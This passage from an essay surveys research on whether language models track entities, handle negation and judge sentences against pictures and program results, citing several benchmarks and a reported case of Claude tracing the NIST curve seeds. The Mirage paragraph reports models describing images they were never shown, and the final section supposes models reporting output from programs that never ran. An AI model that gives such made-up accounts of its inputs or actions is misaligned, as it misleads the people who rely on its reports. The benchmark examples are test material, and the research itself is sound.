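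The scoring is debatable, because someone who was running downstairs may well have arrived by the end of the story. "Can't decide" would be a reasonable answer, and the instructions allowed it. But the models answered something other than "true" or "false" only 9% of the time, so such answers don't explain the low scores. The models seem to have answered as if Lena had arrived, perhaps because characters in stories usually finish what they start. Presenting the event without the rest of the story didn't solve the problem. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

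Models are much better at following objects through a story. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, used a program to write stories about people tidying their rooms. In an easy one, Lila puts a bookmark in a bag and then moves it to a drawer. Harder ones interleave the movements of several objects. Forty-eight people had 40 seconds to read each story. When asked to name an object's final location, they were right 87% of the time for the easiest stories and 65% for the hardest ones they saw. The versions of Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 with about 70 billion parameters made almost no mistakes at any level of difficulty.

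Accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points when the stories replaced familiar objects with invented ones, such as a "kel" instead of a key, or had characters tidy away volcanoes or happiness. The models were therefore not relying on where familiar objects usually are.

Drożdż and Heilbron also report human-level tracking in a model with only 410 million parameters, but the evidence for this is weaker. For small models, they compared the probabilities of two continuations, one of which had the character take the object from the wrong place. In several of their examples, the story never mentions the wrong place. If Dora has put a photo in a bag, for instance, the wrong continuation has her take it out of a drawer. A model could choose correctly just by giving higher probability to words already in the story. This shortcut doesn't explain the results of the larger models, which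 also had to name the location in stories that mentioned several containers.

To follow an object, a reader also has to know whether the story has introduced one. "It was away on the meadow" makes sense after "The farmer owned a cow", but after "The farmer didn't own a cow", "it" has nothing to refer to. *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability that six small or older models gave to such continuations, and asked 104 people which versions were more acceptable. All six models gave the continuation a higher probability when the farmer owned a cow.

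However, "It was not the case that the farmer didn't own a cow" is true in the same situations as "The farmer owned a cow", and three of the models had trouble giving a continuation about the cow a higher probability after it than after the plain denial. Most did better when the continuation began with "In fact". But all six then gave "In fact, it was just away on the meadow" a higher probability after a sentence saying the farmer didn't own a cow than after one saying he did. People's preferences stayed the same. "In fact" often follows a denial, so the models were probably responding to the phrase and not to whether there was a cow in the story. The experiment measured only the probabilities the models gave to text, though, and a model might give a strange text a high probability but still answer correctly, if asked, that there was no cow.

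The stories about tidying come closest to testing truth conditions, because the question stays the same while the situation changes. Success with invented objects rules out the explanation that models merely associate objects with places. But the situation is described to the model in sentences, so, as with the beakers, the model may only be tracking what the description entails.

### Situations in pictures

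A picture can settle questions that a description of it leaves open. "John is feeding his cats" doesn't tell us whether he has at least three, but a photograph of the scene might. This caused labelling errors when researchers adapted an inference test by replacing its first sentences, which were captions of photographs, with the photographs themselves. They kept the old labels for whether the second sentence was true, false or undecided. Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef (2025) report in *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* that 39% of the "undecided" labels in the parts used for evaluation were then wrong, mainly because the photographs contained more information than the captions.

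A picture test is useful only if the model needs the picture to answer the questions. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models the questions from six widely used tests without the images, and didn't mention that the images were missing. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and often described images they hadn't been shown. A small text-only model, trained on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray test, outperformed radiologists on new questions from the same test. Tests can avoid this problem. In *The BLA Benchmark* (2023), people judged whether sentences were correct for a given image and were right more than 85% of the time, while text-only models did no better than chance.

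The most reliable way to prevent guessing is to pair each sentence with two pictures, one that makes it true and one that makes it false. *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (Gu, Leong and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, NaturalBench. Each group in the test has two similar pictures and two questions, and the answer to each question differs between the pictures. For example, one picture might show two cats and a dog, and the other two dogs and a cat, with the questions "Are there more cats than dogs?" and "Are there more dogs than cats?" A model that ignores the pictures must give the same answer to a question both times, so it gets half of the answers right but never a whole group.

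*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) tested the small open models Qwen3-VL and Gemma-3 on the 1,900 groups in NaturalBench. With the picture and the question repeated in the prompt, which improved the scores, they got about 38% and 25% of the groups completely right. Tossing a coin for each answer would get about 6% right. The models were clearly using the pictures, but not reliably.

Another test, Winoground, uses groups of two pictures and two captions. The captions contain the same words in a different order, such as "a cat chasing a dog" and "a dog chasing a cat", so recognising the animals is not enough to match them to the pictures. The model scores how well each caption fits each picture. By the standard measure, it passes a group only if both correct pairings score higher than both incorrect ones. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) report in *Test-Time Matching* that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 passed 69.75%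 of the groups, compared with an estimated 85.5% for people.

They consider this measure too strict and propose that a model should pass if the correct pairing has the higher total. Here are some invented scores:

| Picture | "A cat chasing a dog" | "A dog chasing a cat" |
|---|---|---|
| A cat chases a dog | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| A dog chases a cat | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The model fails the standard measure because it scores "a cat chasing a dog" higher with the wrong picture (0.7) than with the right one (0.6). But it passes the new measure because the correct pairing has a higher total score (1.5) than the wrong one (1.2).

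GPT-4.1 scored 91.38% on the new measure, which the paper describes as better than people. This comparison is unfair because the human score comes from the old measure. Anyone who passes the old measure also passes the new one, so people would score at least 85.5% on the new one and perhaps much more. Random scores also pass the new measure half the time and the old one a sixth of the time. Most importantly, the new measure builds in the information that each caption belongs to exactly one of the pictures. Someone judging whether a sentence is true of a single situation doesn't have that information, so the lower score from the old measure is more relevant to truth conditions.

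More recent models rely heavily on images and videos when the questions require them. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on 522 questions about images and videos, such as whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director. Without the images and videos, the model scored 6.6%, mostly by guessing correctly on questions with two possible answers.

A model can score low on picture tests for reasons unrelated to truth conditions. *Can Vision-Language Models Infer Speaker's Ignorance?* (2025) asked models whether a text was "appropriate" for an image. "John has at least two cats" is true of a picture of John with his three cats, but it is an odd description, so a model could reject the sentence even if it has access to what makes it true.

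Other tests require a prediction. *DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) uses pairs of almost identical pictures of ramps, seesaws and dominoes, and asks who would die if someone pushed a ball. In one pair, a slightly wider counterweight determines whether a spiked seesaw tips onto a person lying under it. Leading models were right about everyone in both pictures in at most 40% of the pairs. When the prompt gave them the deciding calculation and the quantities it required, they were right 80% to 92% of the time about the person whose fate differed between the pictures. Describing the objects' exact positions in words barely helped, so misreading the picture was not the main problem. People, too, can know what "The seesaw will hit her" means and be wrong about whether it will.

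### Whether adding vision changes the argument

The paired tests rule out the explanation that models judge a sentence by its wording alone. Because the situation is shown in a picture rather than described in words, they also make it harder to say that the model is only following entailments between sentences. But every model that passes them was trained on pictures, so a sceptic can say that their success does not count against the original objection, which was about learning from text.

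This reply works for the claim about text-only models, but not for the general claim that language models can relate words only to other words, because many current language models process images. In Marconi's terms, such a model has some referential competence, because it can call an animal "cat" when given a picture of it. In the example of the two communities that write identical texts about John's pets, photographs captioned "John's cats" would show cats in one community and dogs in the other, so models trained on them would differ.

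It is harder to say how much of the ability comes from text. Meta built Llama 3.2 Vision by attaching an image adapter to a finished text model. According to Pitta and colleagues, the text model's weights stayed fixed while the adapter learned from 6 billion pairs of images and texts. The combined system correctly answered 75.2% of the questions on a general test about images. The text model had learned whatever it contributed to this score before it had any access to pictures. But the adapter accounts for about 3 billion of the system's 11 billion weights, and 6 billion pairs are far more help than the few examples of "left" that enabled GPT-3 to use "right".

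Vision doesn't guarantee good judgements either. When Pitta and colleagues asked the same system whether photographs made sentences true, false or undecided, it was right only 41% of the time, and its answers often changed when the prompt listed the three options in a different order. Further training on the task raised its accuracy to 83.3%.

A system called CLOSE separates the contributions of text and vision more clearly. It learned to judge sentences against captions, then judged them against photographs about as well as a system trained on photographs. Pitta and colleagues take this as a sign that the test may require little visual information. But CLOSE received the photographs during the test, so it may have applied what it had learned about described situations to photographed ones. It could do this because its encoder had already learned from captioned pictures to give a picture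 and its caption similar vectors. If this explanation is right, a system can learn from text how a sentence's truth depends on the situation, though CLOSE needed pictures to connect the words to what they depict.

A sceptic can still object more generally that an image reaches the model as numbers, so the model only relates one set of symbols to another. Searle said the same about a robot's camera. This objection no longer depends on the limits of text, and it would apply equally to the signals that travel from a person's eyes to their brain, unless the sceptic can say what people have that the model lacks.

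### Results from a system's own actions

Many current systems can search the web, run programs and read the results. These results can change a model's answer without changing its weights, unlike the training feedback discussed earlier. The most informative cases are ones where people have written something false, because a model that repeats what it has read will be wrong.

One such case concerns elliptic-curve cryptography, a widely used method of encrypting and signing messages. Some US standards for it depend on long "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000. Some people suspected that the agency had chosen the seeds to create a secret weakness. An NSA employee remembered that the seeds came from a joke phrase, and people curious about their origin searched for the phrase.

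*Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the real source of the NIST elliptic curve seeds in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that started from a computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, October 2026).

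An answer like this is hard to find, but anyone can check it without trusting Claude's explanation, by running the generator and comparing its output with the published numbers. Each seed is 160 bits long, so it has about 10⁴⁸ possible values. If a search tried a trillion combinations of generator and starting time, the chance of producing a given seed by accident would be less than one in 10³⁶.

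Claude's answer contradicted the story that had guided the human search, so it was not just repeating the received account. Claude still needed text, since the seeds are published and programmers have often written about starting generators from the clock. But text also contained the false explanation, and only a comparison with the actual seeds could show which explanation was right. If the seeds had come from a joke phrase, the clock-based generator would not have produced them. The answer therefore depended on how the seeds had come about, not only on what people had written. In Reynolds's terms, the answer had live answerability, because a new discrepancy could still change it.

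This is a single success that a company chose to announce. It shows that a system built on a language model can correct a mistaken account, but not how often such systems do so or how often they accept the mistake. It is also evidence about the model together with the computer that ran its programs.

The subject was also unusually favourable, because a seed is a number and can appear in full in a prompt, while a cat can only be described or photographed. To check the answer, the system had to compare strings of digits, which a sceptic can call a relation among symbols. But the conclusion, "The seeds came from a random number generator", was about more than symbols. It is true because of what happened on a computer before 2000, and the matching digits are evidence of that event, much as a paw print is evidence of a cat. The sceptic could reply that the model had learned from text how to infer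 the event from the digits.

For ordinary words, even unlimited feedback of this kind would not rule out the swap between cats and dogs. Suppose a system queries a device in John's house called a "cat counter", and the device returns "3". In the second community, a device with the same name counts dogs and also returns "3". The system can't determine from the result which animal "cat" stands for. But John's cats now affect the system's answers in one community, and his dogs do in the other, without anyone writing about them. For someone who thinks that causation fixes reference, this is a more direct connection than a text-only model has, although people still had to build and name the counter.

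Researchers could measure how much such systems rely on program results by borrowing the controls from picture tests. They could let a system run its programs, replace some of the results with equally plausible false ones, and see whether its conclusions change. They could also withhold the results, since a model that describes missing pictures might also report the output of a program that never ran. To create many conflicts between text and fact, they could write software manuals that misdescribe what certain functions do. A system that relied on the manual would keep making the same mistake, while one that relied on results would start to describe the functions correctly after using them.
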